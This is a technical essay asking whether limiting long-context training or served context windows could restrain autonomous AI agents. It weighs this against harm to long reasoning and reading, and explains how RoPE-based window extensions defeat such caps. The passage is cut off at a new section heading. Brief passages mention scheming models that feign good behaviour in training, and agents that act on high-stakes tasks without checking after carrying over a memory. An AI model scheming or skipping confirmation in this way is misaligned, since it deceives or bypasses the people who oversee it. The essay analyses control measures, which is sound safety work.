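# Long-context training as a shared requirement of extended reasoning and autonomous agents

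## What a context window is and why limiting it might restrain agents

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes the probability of each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can attend to at once.

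Two uses of these models are most likely to reach that limit. A model working on a difficult problem writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) before it answers, and this text can run to tens of thousands of tokens. An agent is a model run in a loop. It acts, for example by executing a command or opening a web page, sees the result and decides what to do next, and the record of these steps keeps growing. Developers support both uses with long-context training, which means training on long sequences, usually late in pretraining, so that a model can use a longer window. If agents depend on that capacity, limiting it might keep them to shorter tasks, but it might also severely impair long reasoning, document analysis and scientific work, which rely on the same capacity.

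### How reasoning and tool results fill one window

According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in the Gemini models is about four characters, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimates that a one-million-token window can hold ten copies of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*.

Attention connects the tokens inside the window. For each token, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of token i's query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every token j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The weight wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d), where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The output for token i is the sum of the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight. A pronoun on page 50 can therefore draw on a name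 from page 1 if page 1 is still in the window.

A token outside the context window receives no attention weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes language models as stateless, meaning that each call starts from scratch with only the text in the window and what the model's weights retain from training. An agent can use its previous steps only because the harness, the program around the model, sends the history back with each new call.

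Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, lists what counts toward the limit: instructions, tool definitions, messages, images, documents, tool results and the model's output, including its reasoning. The table below follows a hypothetical coding agent with a 32,000-token window that has been asked to repair a failing test in billing software.

| What enters the window | Tokens | Running total |
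| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Instructions and tool definitions | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| The user's request | 50 | 3,050 |
| Reasoning: run the test before reading any code | 400 | 3,450 |
| Command that runs the test | 50 | 3,500 |
| Tool result: the test log | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| Reasoning: the totals differ by one cent, so rounding is the suspect | 2,000 | 11,500 |
| Command that opens the billing module | 50 | 11,550 |
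| Tool result: the text of the module | 9,000 | 20,550 |
| Reasoning: compare two rounding rules and choose one | 5,000 | 25,550 |
| Edit to the module, and command that reruns the test | 450 | 26,000 |
| Tool result: the second test log | 6,000 | 32,000 |

Reasoning took 7,400 tokens of this window and tool results took 21,000. The second log shows whether the repair worked, but the model has no room left to write anything about it. Anthropic's recent models stop generating when they reach the limit, and the service refuses any request whose input alone exceeds it. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes how a long-running agent's session stalls when the provider rejects such a request.

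A harness can free space in the context window by truncating the history, which drops the oldest part without summarising it, or by compacting it, which replaces a long history with a shorter version so that work continues in a fresh window. It can also discard old reasoning. Anthropic's service does this automatically on older Claude models once a turn is over, but Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward and other recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, which leaves less space for new tool results.

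### Six quantities that are easy to confuse

People use "context length" for several different things, and a limit on one of them need not limit the others.

The training length is the length of the longest sequences on which a developer trained the model. The served window is the longest context that the developer, or whoever runs the harness, permits in use. An operator can serve a model with a far smaller window than its training would support, and techniques exist for extending a window after a model's release. The effective context length, up to which a model uses its context reliably, is often much shorter than the served window. Epoch AI used two long-context benchmarks, with data up to June 2025, to estimate the longest input at which models still reach 80% accuracy. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with a window of 10 million tokens, fell below 80% at about 460 tokens. OpenAI's o3, with a window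 of 200,000 tokens, still reached 80% at about 126,000.

The total number of tokens used on a task is the sum over all calls to the model. The invented agent completed three calls, with inputs of 3,050, 9,500 and 20,550 tokens, because each call included the history so far. With 7,950 tokens of output, the total is 41,050, more than the window holds. A small window doesn't limit this total, because an agent that clears its window whenever it fills up can use millions of tokens.

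In that case, the carry-over matters, meaning whatever text or state passes from one window to the next. It can be a summary, a file of notes, or the work itself, such as the corrected billing module, which is stored on disk outside the window. If the harness opened a new window with only the line "rounding rule changed, check the test log", the hypothetical agent could probably finish its job.

The task horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured in the time a skilled human needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, popularised this measure. No fixed rate converts tokens into hours of human work. Epoch AI calculates that an agent that records its work as screenshots, at 250 tokens an image and two images a second, uses one million tokens in about half an hour. It also estimates that what a person reads and thinks in a working day comes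 to roughly 100,000 tokens of text, and at that rate one million tokens would cover ten working days.

### What a long window costs in memory

When a model adds a token to a text, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so software stores them instead of recomputing them. This store, the key-value cache, grows with each token by a fixed amount determined by the model's design.

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, each of which carries out attention afresh. Each layer has 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values), with 128 dimensions per head. Every token needs both a key and a value, and each number occupies two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision:

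32 layers × 8 heads × 128 dimensions × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

That is 128 KiB for each token of about four characters. At the 8K window Meta released the model with, the full cache takes 1 GiB. At 128K tokens it takes 16 GiB, slightly more than the model's weights. At 1M tokens it takes 128 GiB, and a provider needs a separate cache for each conversation it is serving. The design already saves memory by having 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads. With a separate key and value for every query head, the cache at 1M tokens would take 512 GiB.

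As a prompt gets longer, the computation needed to process it grows faster than the memory. Each token attends to every token before it, so a prompt 128 times as long requires about 16,000 times as many comparisons between queries and keys.

Newer designs reduce both requirements by limiting how many tokens most layers attend to. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, five of every six layers in Google's Gemma 4 models attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens (four of every five in the 2.3-billion-parameter model), and the remaining layer attends to the whole context. A local layer's cache stops growing once its window is full. If Llama 3 8B had the five-to-one pattern, its cache at 1M tokens would shrink from 128 GiB to about 21 GiB, plus a small fixed amount for the local layers. Gemma 4 saves more memory by sharing caches between layers and by using keys as values in the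 global layers, so that it stores one vector instead of two. Google reports that these measures together shrink the global cache by up to 37.5%.

Cost alone may not keep context windows small. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* reports windows of up to 256K tokens for Gemma 4, a family of open models that anyone can download and run.

### How long windows have become

Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* traces the context windows of OpenAI's models from 512 tokens for GPT-1 in 2018 to 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020, and then to 128,000 for later versions of GPT-4. Growth was much faster from mid-2023, with the longest windows expanding about 30-fold per year according to Epoch AI, whose data end in June 2025.

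The leading models have not kept to that rate since. At 30-fold a year, a window of one million tokens in June 2025 would have become one of more than 100 million by November 2026. Instead, developers have settled near one million:

- Anthropic gives 1M tokens for its current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and the small Claude Haiku 5.5, and 200K for many older ones.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, split into at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output.
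- Google's Gemini 4 Neon, launched on 18 November 2026, has up to one million for input and output combined, as NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports from the model's documentation.
- Meta claims 1M for Muse Ember, its smallest model, in an announcement that ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) quotes.

Cost is probably part of the explanation. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was too expensive to run. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-6 Astra once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. But the evidence is mixed, because Anthropic charges its standard rate across the whole window on every model with a 1-million-token window except Haiku 5.5.

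Progress has been clearer in how well models use their context windows. On Epoch AI's two benchmarks, the input length at which the best models reach 80% accuracy rose more than 250-fold in nine months. Models still differed widely in early 2026. *The million token models*, a newsletter article, cites a test of tracking details across one million tokens on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.3%, though both advertised the same window. Google now reports that Gemini 4 Neon scores 95.2% on GraphWalks, which tests reasoning over inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens. That is a developer's own figure on one benchmark, but it suggests that the gap between served window and effective length is closing, which would weaken any restraint the gap provided.

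### The case for a limit

An agent accumulates history as it works, and a model without its own memory can use only the history in its window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that no fixed window can hold the observations, tool outputs and reasoning of an agent that works for several days. Unless the agent has some external memory, it permanently loses any event that leaves the window, and a shorter window loses events sooner. At Epoch AI's figure of 500 tokens a second for screenshots, a window of 8,000 tokens holds 16 seconds of computer use. An agent with so little access to its earlier work should have trouble with a task that takes a person a week.

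Early agents had this trouble. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, reports that GPT-3 lost access to the start of any task longer than 2,048 tokens. It also cites researchers who saw an agent keep returning to minor problems, unable to consider its overall progress, until the task failed. Some agents proposed the same question in every round. These small context windows restrained agents, though nobody intended them as a safety measure.

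Limiting context might restrain agents more on long tasks than present measurements suggest. The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* raises the possibility that the tasks behind METR's trend are in effect selected for needing little memory. Longer projects have subtasks that depend on one another, and an agent has to know which of them it has finished. If the essay is right, a cap on context would leave short, useful tasks mostly unaffected and restrict the long ones, as an advocate of a cap would want.

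Limiting context length during training could restrain agents more than limiting it during use. Developers improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI argues that longer windows allow longer attempts, and that long-context inference could be crucial for extending reasoning models to tasks that take weeks or months. A cap on the length of training attempts would therefore keep agents from practicing such long tasks, while a cap during use would only limit the space they have to carry them out.

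There is a separate safety argument for keeping histories short. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) considers a coding agent controlling a robot arm. Over hundreds of steps, the context fills with tens of thousands of tokens, while the instruction to avoid an obstacle stays near the beginning, where the model uses it less and less reliably. The paper also cites evidence that even trained safety behaviour weakens in sufficiently long contexts. A short window would keep the agent closer to its instructions, but only if the window still contains them. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), which studies whether agents keep respecting their operators' constraints during ordinary tasks, tested this by removing parts of the context. Its results suggest that omitting the operator's constraints is unsafe, but shortening the context is not inherently so. Any cap would therefore need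 a harness that restores those constraints in each new window.

A cap on the context window also has the practical advantage of being a number. Developers already publish the window's size on their specification pages, and a regulator or customer could test in an afternoon whether a served model stays within the cap. A limit on "autonomy" would be much harder to test.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to limit context length in order to shorten agents' task horizons. The closest works recommend other measures. The robot study removes the obstacle from the context and has separate tools check each route before the arm moves. *The Missing Boundary* recommends keeping constraints as persistent control state while the rest of the history shrinks. *The Memory Trap* (2026), which examines harm that arises from harmless memories, recommends that agents preserve the scope in which each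 memory was formed. In related work, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that the length of training episodes affects the chance that a model acquires the goals needed for scheming, i.e., for feigning good behaviour in training in pursuit of aims beyond it. But an episode in his sense is a stretch of training whose results shape the model's incentives, and it may span many context windows or a small part of one.

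### The objection: reasoning and reading need the same room

A cap on context windows would affect other uses of a model as well as agents. If the invented coding agent had only 16,000 tokens, it could not open the billing module and keep its history. With the same limit, a model could not read a 20,000-word contract in one piece, since the contract comes to at least 25,000 tokens by Google's rule of thumb. Nor could it write a 30,000-token proof attempt without losing the beginning. Anthropic and OpenAI both let their leading models generate up to 128,000 tokens in a single response, and a cap low enough to trouble agents would rule out most of that range. It would also hamper safety work that involves checking what models produce, because, as Epoch AI observes, verifying a long piece of model output takes a long chain of thought.

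Even if one accepts this trade-off, a more damaging objection is that a cap might do most harm to the uses it was supposed to spare, because agents could escape it while reasoning and reading could not. Much agentic work leaves its results outside the window, in files, databases and test reports, where an agent can retrieve them after starting a fresh window. A half-finished proof has fewer good places to stop and resume, and a contract in which clause 3 alters the meaning of clause 90 is awkward to read in pieces.

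Any fixed cap would probably also become less restrictive over time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens than before. If each step of a task takes fewer tokens, more steps fit in the same window, and an agent can take on longer tasks.

The objection is weakest where it relies on agents carrying information from one window to the next. Epoch AI concedes that tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which approaches tend to fail, is hard to store in a text summary. The information that does carry over can also mislead. *The Memory Trap* reports experiments in which a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up later led agents to act on high-stakes tasks without checking. An agent that works through many small windows may therefore lose track of its task or apply the wrong lesson. Still,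 the proposal would succeed only if carry-over were poor enough to stop agents on long tasks, while long reasoning either worked with equally poor carry-over or needed very little of it.

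## Giving a released model a longer window: the Llama extensions

A developer could build a cap into the model itself by leaving out long-context training. This is easy to do, because developers save long sequences, which take more compute, for a separate stage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta raised the context window of its largest model, Llama 3 405B, from 8K to 128K tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion training tokens. Meta moved to a greater length only once the model had regained its scores on short tasks and could find a fact planted in a text of the current length, known as a "needle in a haystack".

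A model released without long-context training may not keep its short window, because anyone who downloads the weights can continue training it. In 2023, researchers inside and outside Meta did this with LLaMA and Llama 2, whose windows were 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Their methods are now old, but later work builds on them.

### How a model represents position

The dot product of a query and a key is the same wherever the two tokens stand, so a model needs some other way to represent word order. The Llama models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), as do all the models compared in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025). RoPE splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position m, pair j turns by m·ωⱼ radians, where

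ωⱼ = θ^(−2j/d), for j = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

Here d is the number of entries in the vector and θ (theta) is a constant called the base, 10,000 in LLaMA. The rotations affect the dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n only through their difference, (m − n)·ωⱼ, so the score depends on the contents of the two tokens and the distance between them.

The pairs turn at different speeds. LLaMA 7B has 128 entries per vector, which form 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest needs about 54,000. Within a window of 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair turns by less than 14 degrees, and 23 pairs don't complete a circle.

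Beyond the trained length, these slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. At a distance of 8,000 tokens, the slowest pair has turned by 53 degrees, and training has done nothing to keep the attention score reasonable there. Under RoPE, the score is a sum of waves as a function of distance. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) fit curves of this kind in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* and show that one can stay roughly between −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048 but exceed 8,000 further out.

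Since attention weights add up to one, a single enormous score takes weight away from every other token. The model can then lose nearby text as well as distant text, and fail to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900. Chen and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token (a perplexity of 7 is like choosing among seven equally likely tokens). On a collection of books, LLaMA 7B's perplexity rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model's.

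Training on longer text with RoPE unchanged hardly extends the window a model can use. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B this way for 10,000 steps with a target of 8,192 tokens. In a passkey test, where the model has to recall a five-digit number hidden in repetitive filler, its effective window had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* that Llama 2 could not use text beyond 4,000 to 6,000 tokens even after extensive training on long sequences. A small change to RoPE's rotations removes most of the difficulty. Without it, withholding long-context training might have been a fairly durable restriction.

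### Position interpolation

Chen and colleagues squeezed the new positions into the old range. To extend a window from L to L′ tokens, they replaced each position m with m·L/L′. For an extension from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, position 8,000 becomes

8,000 × 2,048 / 8,192 = 2,000

The slowest pair now turns by 13 degrees instead of 53, which keeps it within its trained range. Position 8,001 becomes 2,000.25, a value that did not appear in training, but RoPE's formula accepts fractions and its waves are smooth. The score at a fractional position therefore stays close to the scores at the whole numbers on either side. Chen and colleagues prove that it differs from a straight line between those two scores by at most d·h/295, where h is the largest query-key product of any pair. The corresponding bound for distances longer than those in training is at least 2·d·h, about 600 times as large.

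The model must still be trained on the finer spacing. Without further training, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 16 when extended to 8,192 tokens and 112 when extended to 16,384. After 1,000 steps, or about four billion tokens, a version with a 32,768-token window had a perplexity of 6.8 at full length, better than the original model's at 2,048. It reached its whole window in the passkey test after only 200 steps, although the test was lenient and required only a 20% success rate at each distance. A 16K version summarising government reports scored 60.0 on one measure of word overlap with human summaries, between two specialised models at 58.7 and 61.3.

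Interpolation makes the model worse on short texts because it slows the fast pairs as well. In the 32,768-token version, adjacent tokens differ by less than 4 degrees in the fastest pair, down from 57. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, fell from 76.1% to 64.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that these questions may require close attention to word order.

### Raising theta

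A larger theta greatly slows the slow pairs but doesn't change the fastest, whose frequency is always one. The idea came from a Reddit post by a pseudonymous user, bloc97, in June 2023. Meta soon used it in Code Llama, a family of programming models built on Llama 2. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) raised theta from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens. They trained the 7B model for 3,000 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, and the 13B model for 10,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens.

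Code Llama remained stable on inputs of up to 100,000 tokens, six times the length of its training sequences. The rotation angles make this less surprising. With the new base, the slowest pair turns by only 7 degrees over 100,000 tokens, compared with 27 degrees over Llama 2's original 4,096. All 18 pairs that never completed a circle in the original window stay within the range of angles they covered there, even at 100,000 tokens.

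Xiong and colleagues also raised the base, but trained for much longer. They used 400 billion tokens over 100,000 steps, with sequences of 32,768 tokens for the smaller models and 16,384 for the larger. They tested the models mainly on questions about long documents. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, the 70B model's score rose from 53.0 to 79.7. Scores on short tasks, including mathematics, also rose, and the researchers attribute this to the extra computation and to knowledge in the new long texts.

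They also compared late extension with training on long sequences from the start, and found that late extension was about as effective and took less compute. A developer who trains a model only on short sequences therefore does little to hinder someone who wants to lengthen its window later.

### YaRN

In *YaRN* (2023), Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues treated fast and slow pairs differently. They worked at Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, and were extending a model that a large developer had released with a short window.

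Their method counts the circles, r, that each pair completes within the original window. For Llama models, a pair that completes more than 32 keeps its frequency, because it encodes the order of nearby tokens. A pair that completes less than one has its frequency divided by s, the ratio of the new window to the old, exactly as in position interpolation. The pairs in between get a mixture:

ω′ⱼ = (1 − γ)·ωⱼ/s + γ·ωⱼ

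where γ rises steadily from 0 at r = 1 to 1 at r = 32. In Llama 2 this leaves 21 of the 64 pairs untouched, slows 18 by the full factor and adjusts 25 partially. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by (0.1·ln s + 1)², about 1.8 for a 32-fold extension, which concentrates the weights on fewer tokens.

Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 400 steps on 64K-token excerpts from books, which gave it a 64K window. Another 200 steps on excerpts of the same length, with s set to 32, extended the window to 128K. The two rounds used about 2.5 billion tokens and 384 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that comes to less than 800 dollars.

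In tests on long mathematical documents, perplexity kept falling as the context grew to 128K tokens, and the model retrieved the passkey in 99.4% of trials at lengths up to 128K. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 43.8 to 41.7.

The table compares the four efforts for seven-billion-parameter models. The GPU-hours come from Peng and colleagues, and the token totals follow from the published step counts and batch sizes.

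| Work | Original window | Extra training | Window reached | A100 GPU-hours |
| --- | ---: | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Chen and colleagues | 2,048 | 1,000 steps, about 4 billion tokens | 32,768 | 640 (for a 16K window) |
| Rozière and colleagues | 4,096 | 3,000 steps, about 6 billion tokens | about 100,000 | 6,400 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 4,096 | 100,000 steps, 400 billion tokens | 32,768 | 64,000 |
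| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 | 600 steps, about 2.5 billion tokens | 131,072 | 384 |

### What extension takes now

Developers still follow much the same recipe. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, they usually extend in two stages, with long texts making up 25 to 30% of the data and totals ranging from 20 billion to 800 billion tokens. Research groups use fewer tokens. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes a pool of models trained on 140 billion tokens each and then extended to 64K with 10 billion more. *SpectralShift* (2026) uses 10 billion tokens to extend Gated DeltaNet models to 32K. Their design differs from Llama's but includes some attention layers with RoPE. *Instella* (2025), an open model with three billion parameters, was extended from 4K to 128K in two stages of 20 billion tokens. The second stage used sequences of up to 256K, twice the target length.

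It is less clear how much long text this requires. Xiong and colleagues found that abundant long text was not the key to good results and that data quality often mattered more. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024), which extended Llama 2 on only 5 billion tokens, found that long sequences had to appear more often than they naturally would. An ordinary mixture was insufficient, even though about 30% of it was longer than 4K tokens. The difference in budget may explain the disagreement, since even a small share of Xiong and colleagues' 400 billion tokens is a lot of long text. Either way, the data would be hard to withhold, since Peng and colleagues used a public collection of books and both 2026 projects drew on Longmino, a dataset released with the open Olmo models.

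Some methods need almost no training. *AdaRoPE* (2026) keeps the weights of Llama 3 8B fixed and tunes only the frequencies and scaling of its rotary position embeddings. With as few as 100 samples, it extended the window from 8K to 64K tokens and did significantly better than YaRN on long-context tasks. Those 100 samples would total only about 6.5 million tokens even if each filled the new window.

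Other methods extend the window without further training. *LaMPE* (2025) remaps distances the model has never encountered into the range it was trained on, and describes an earlier technique, Self-Extend, that does this by grouping. Self-Extend keeps the true positions of each token's w nearest neighbours and gives more distant tokens shared positions in groups of G. This extends a trained window of n tokens to (n − w)·G + w. With n = 8,192, w = 1,024 and G = 8, the new window holds 58,368 tokens.

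Commercial developers also use such adjustments. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1M reached a window of 256K tokens through training and about one million through changes applied only at inference, including YaRN. Its served window is about four times its training length, so a cap on training length would not have covered most of it.

### Accepting a long input and using it

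A model may process a long text with low perplexity and still fail to use most of it. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) tested YaRN, without further training, on texts up to twice the trained length. Perplexity stayed low, but the model did about as well as one given only the most recent part of the text, and it couldn't retrieve facts from further back. Perplexity didn't reveal this failure because recent text is usually enough to predict the next word.

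They trace the problem to the slow pairs, which models use to match tokens by meaning. Slowing these pairs shifts attention away from the right tokens, especially at long distances. Any method that keeps the slow pairs within their trained angles has to slow them, so some further training is probably unavoidable as long as the model keeps RoPE.

Their alternative, DroPE, removes the rotations after pretraining. The model can still infer word order, because each token attends only to those before it, but it needs some retraining at its original length. On inputs twice the trained length, a small model using DroPE found the fact belonging to one key among several in 41.6% of trials, compared with 0.5% using YaRN without further training. Gelberg and colleagues also retrained Llama 2 7B on 20 billion tokens, with no sequence longer than its original window. Its average score on three long-document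 tasks rose from 20.0 to a still modest 26.1, while the best RoPE adjustment without training reached 21.9.

Extensions that use training vary widely in quality. Xiong and colleagues compared their 7B model with a YaRN version of Llama 2 7B that had a 128K window, using prompts of at most 16,384 tokens. On QuALITY their model scored 43.2, while the YaRN model, with a window four times as long, scored 32.3. The gap reflects their model's much longer training as well as differences in data and method. Changes other than more training can also improve quality. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* reports a needle-test score of 88.0 for its 7B model, against 27.9 for an earlier extension of Llama 2 7B to 32K.

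*Cracks in the Foundation* found that seemingly minor design choices affect how well a model's window can be extended, and that a model's scores before extension mostly don't predict its long-context scores afterwards. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) notes that the usual methods don't directly address position bias, the tendency to use information better in some parts of a text than in others. Llama 4 Scout fails at lengths far short of its advertised window, which shows that a large developer can have this problem too.

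### Whether a cap on trained length would hold

Capping the trained length of an open-weights model would mostly just delay longer windows. Anyone who downloads the model can change theta in a settings file, find long texts in public datasets and rent the hardware. The cost grows with the model, but not prohibitively. If compute scales in proportion to parameters, YaRN's 384 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters would become about 22,000 for one with 405 billion, or about 45,000 dollars at the same assumed price. Training the model to use the window well may cost many times more, and whoever runs it must still pay for the memory that a long context occupies. A developer who withholds long-context training therefore makes a high-quality long window more expensive for others, but can't prevent them from adding one.

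A licence could forbid extension, but it would be difficult to enforce against people who run the model privately. Defining the cap by the longest training sequence would not be enough either, since a model modified with DroPE would comply. *Cracks in the Foundation* suggests that some designs extend badly. A developer could perhaps choose one of these, but a different extension recipe might still work on it. The older practice of learning a separate vector for each position might not help, because Chen and colleagues conjecture that interpolation would work there too. A cap would also come too late for models already public, such as Gemma 4 with its 256K window.

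Customers can't use these methods on a model served only through an interface, because they have no access to the rotations or the weights. If the provider refuses inputs above 32,000 tokens, a customer can split a task across several windows but can't extend the window itself. This cap limits the served window, but an outsider can't test whether the model was trained at a much greater length.

A cap on training length would protect mainly against leaked weights, and even then a thief would need only the extra training described above to get around it. It would do little to restrain the provider, which has the weights, data and hardware to extend its own model for internal use. Verifying that the provider had not done so would require access to its training records and to the systems that run its own agents.

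## Does reasoning training need long-context training? The 2025 controlled experiments

A cap on training length is easy to undo, but a developer who kept to one would still need to know how much it weakened the model's reasoning. Developers teach models to reason at length partly through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers, and those answers have become much longer. *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares three collections of them. Most answers in NuminaMath-CoT, an early collection, are under 1,000 tokens. The answers in OpenR1-Math-220K and DeepMath-103K were written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and many are above 4,000 tokens, with some above 10,000.

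A model that can't use a context that long may learn little from such answers. Yang and colleagues suspected that weak long-context ability also limits reasoning on short questions. To test this, they gave copies of the same model different long-context abilities and then fine-tuned them on the same data.

### Failed answers and public models

The suspicion came partly from two patterns that Yang and colleagues describe in failed answers. One is repetition, as when a model asked about three touching spheres began to set up the problem and then wrote "let's" over and over. In the other, a model misquotes an expression from the question late in its answer and reasons from the wrong version. Models make similar mistakes with long documents. In three sizes of a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, wrong answers were also longer than right ones and typically ran to more than 10,000 tokens.

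Length alone is weak evidence, though. Hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors, and a model stuck in a loop writes a long answer whatever caused the loop.

Yang and colleagues also compared eight public reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 7B, four with 32K context windows and four with 128K. On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the 32K group averaged 43.28% and the 128K group 49.45%. But the models' developers used different training data, which seems to matter far more than window size. Three generations of OpenThinker, all with 32K windows, scored 25.78%, 40.22% and 64.00%. Scores in the 128K group ranged from 14.67% to 74.67%. Without its best model, that group would average 41.0%, less than the 32K group. On the easier MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the two groups differed by 0.4 points.

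### Llama 3 8B with six values of theta

For the controlled experiment, Yang and colleagues made six variants of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has an 8K window, by multiplying theta (the base that sets the speed of the position rotations) by 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. They then fine-tuned each variant separately on two sets from OpenR1-Math-220K, one with answers of up to 8K tokens and one with answers of 8K to 16K, using the same training settings throughout. Each set had 20,000 samples before they removed those with incorrect answers.

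The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with five attempts at every question. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and the AIME questions are from 2022 to 2024. Where a cell has two scores, the first is for the model trained on short answers and the second is for the model trained on long answers.

| Theta multiplied by | Effective length | MATH500 before fine-tuning | MATH500 after | AIME after | GSM8K after |
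| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 9K | 24.40 | 50.68 / 58.92 | 2.67 / 3.11 | 84.81 / 84.64 |
| 4 | 21K | 20.40 | 52.80 / 61.16 | 3.78 / 5.11 | 85.64 / 85.88 |
| 8 | 29K | 18.96 | 53.12 / 62.24 | 2.89 / 6.89 | 85.90 / 85.79 |
| 16 | 32K | 17.28 | 54.40 / 64.32 | 4.67 / 6.22 | 85.64 / 86.38 |
| 32 | 21K | 15.24 | 53.84 / 61.96 | 3.56 / 7.11 | 85.41 / 86.14 |
| 64 | 17K | 14.20 | 53.28 / 62.36 | 3.11 / 4.67 | 85.56 / 85.25 |

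Averaged over the two training sets, the variant with the longest effective length did best on all three tests. Before fine-tuning, each increase in theta had lowered the model's MATH500 score, but fine-tuning more than made up the loss.

The results with long answers overstate the benefit to reasoning in general, because a model with an effective length of 9K is at a disadvantage when it has to learn from answers of up to 16K. Answers under 8K fit inside its window, so they are the fairer test. With training on these shorter answers, multiplying theta by 16 added 3.7 points on MATH500, compared with 5.4 with the long answers.

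The scores don't follow effective length closely. Multiplying theta by 4 and by 32 gave the same effective length, 21K, yet the two variants differ by a point on MATH500 after training on short answers. Multiplying by 4 was enough to produce more than half of the 3.7-point gain, although that model still failed almost completely at finding a planted fact in 32K tokens. This test also deducts a point for a repetitive answer, so it partly measures the looping that long-context ability is supposed to explain. The AIME results are weak evidence because each variant gave only 450 answers. After training on short answers, the original model got 12 right and the best variant got 21.

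### Whether the model reasoned better or lost its place less often

Even in the short-answer comparison, the models wrote far longer answers in the test than they had seen in training, which complicates the result. On MATH500, the unextended model's right answers averaged 3,189 tokens and its wrong ones 23,145, well beyond its effective length. With theta multiplied by 16, wrong answers averaged 14,921 tokens. Because both models had trained on the same answers, this difference is better evidence for the repetition pattern than the hand-picked examples. It also suggests that much of the gain came from attempts that no longer broke down after leaving the window.

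The GSM8K results support this reading. After training on short answers, the unextended model's answers averaged about 2,200 tokens, well within its window, and multiplying theta by 16 added only 0.8 points. A test that stopped both models at 8K tokens would have helped show whether the gains came from better reasoning or fewer breakdowns, but Yang and colleagues report no such test. The distinction matters for a cap because a developer could handle breakdowns in other ways, such as restarting an attempt or having the model reason in fixed chunks.

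One result suggests a more general benefit. On MMLU-STEM, a set of short science and mathematics questions, the score after fine-tuning rose from 71.06% to 74.27% when theta was multiplied by 16. But a short question can still lead to a long answer, so this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

Yang and colleagues also trained the same Llama model on science and programming answers. Multiplying theta by 16 raised its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 37.27% to 41.92%, and its score on a programming test from 25.34% to 32.27%. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, gained less, going from 88.62% to 89.90% on MATH500 and from 47.56% to 50.17% on AIME. It had started with better long-context ability and was the largest model in the study.

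None of these variants had long-context training before being trained on the reasoning data. Yang and colleagues only changed one number in the model's settings. Their results therefore show that a model benefits from a usable window somewhat longer than its answers, but not that it needs a separate stage of training on long texts.

### Extending Qwen2.5-Math first

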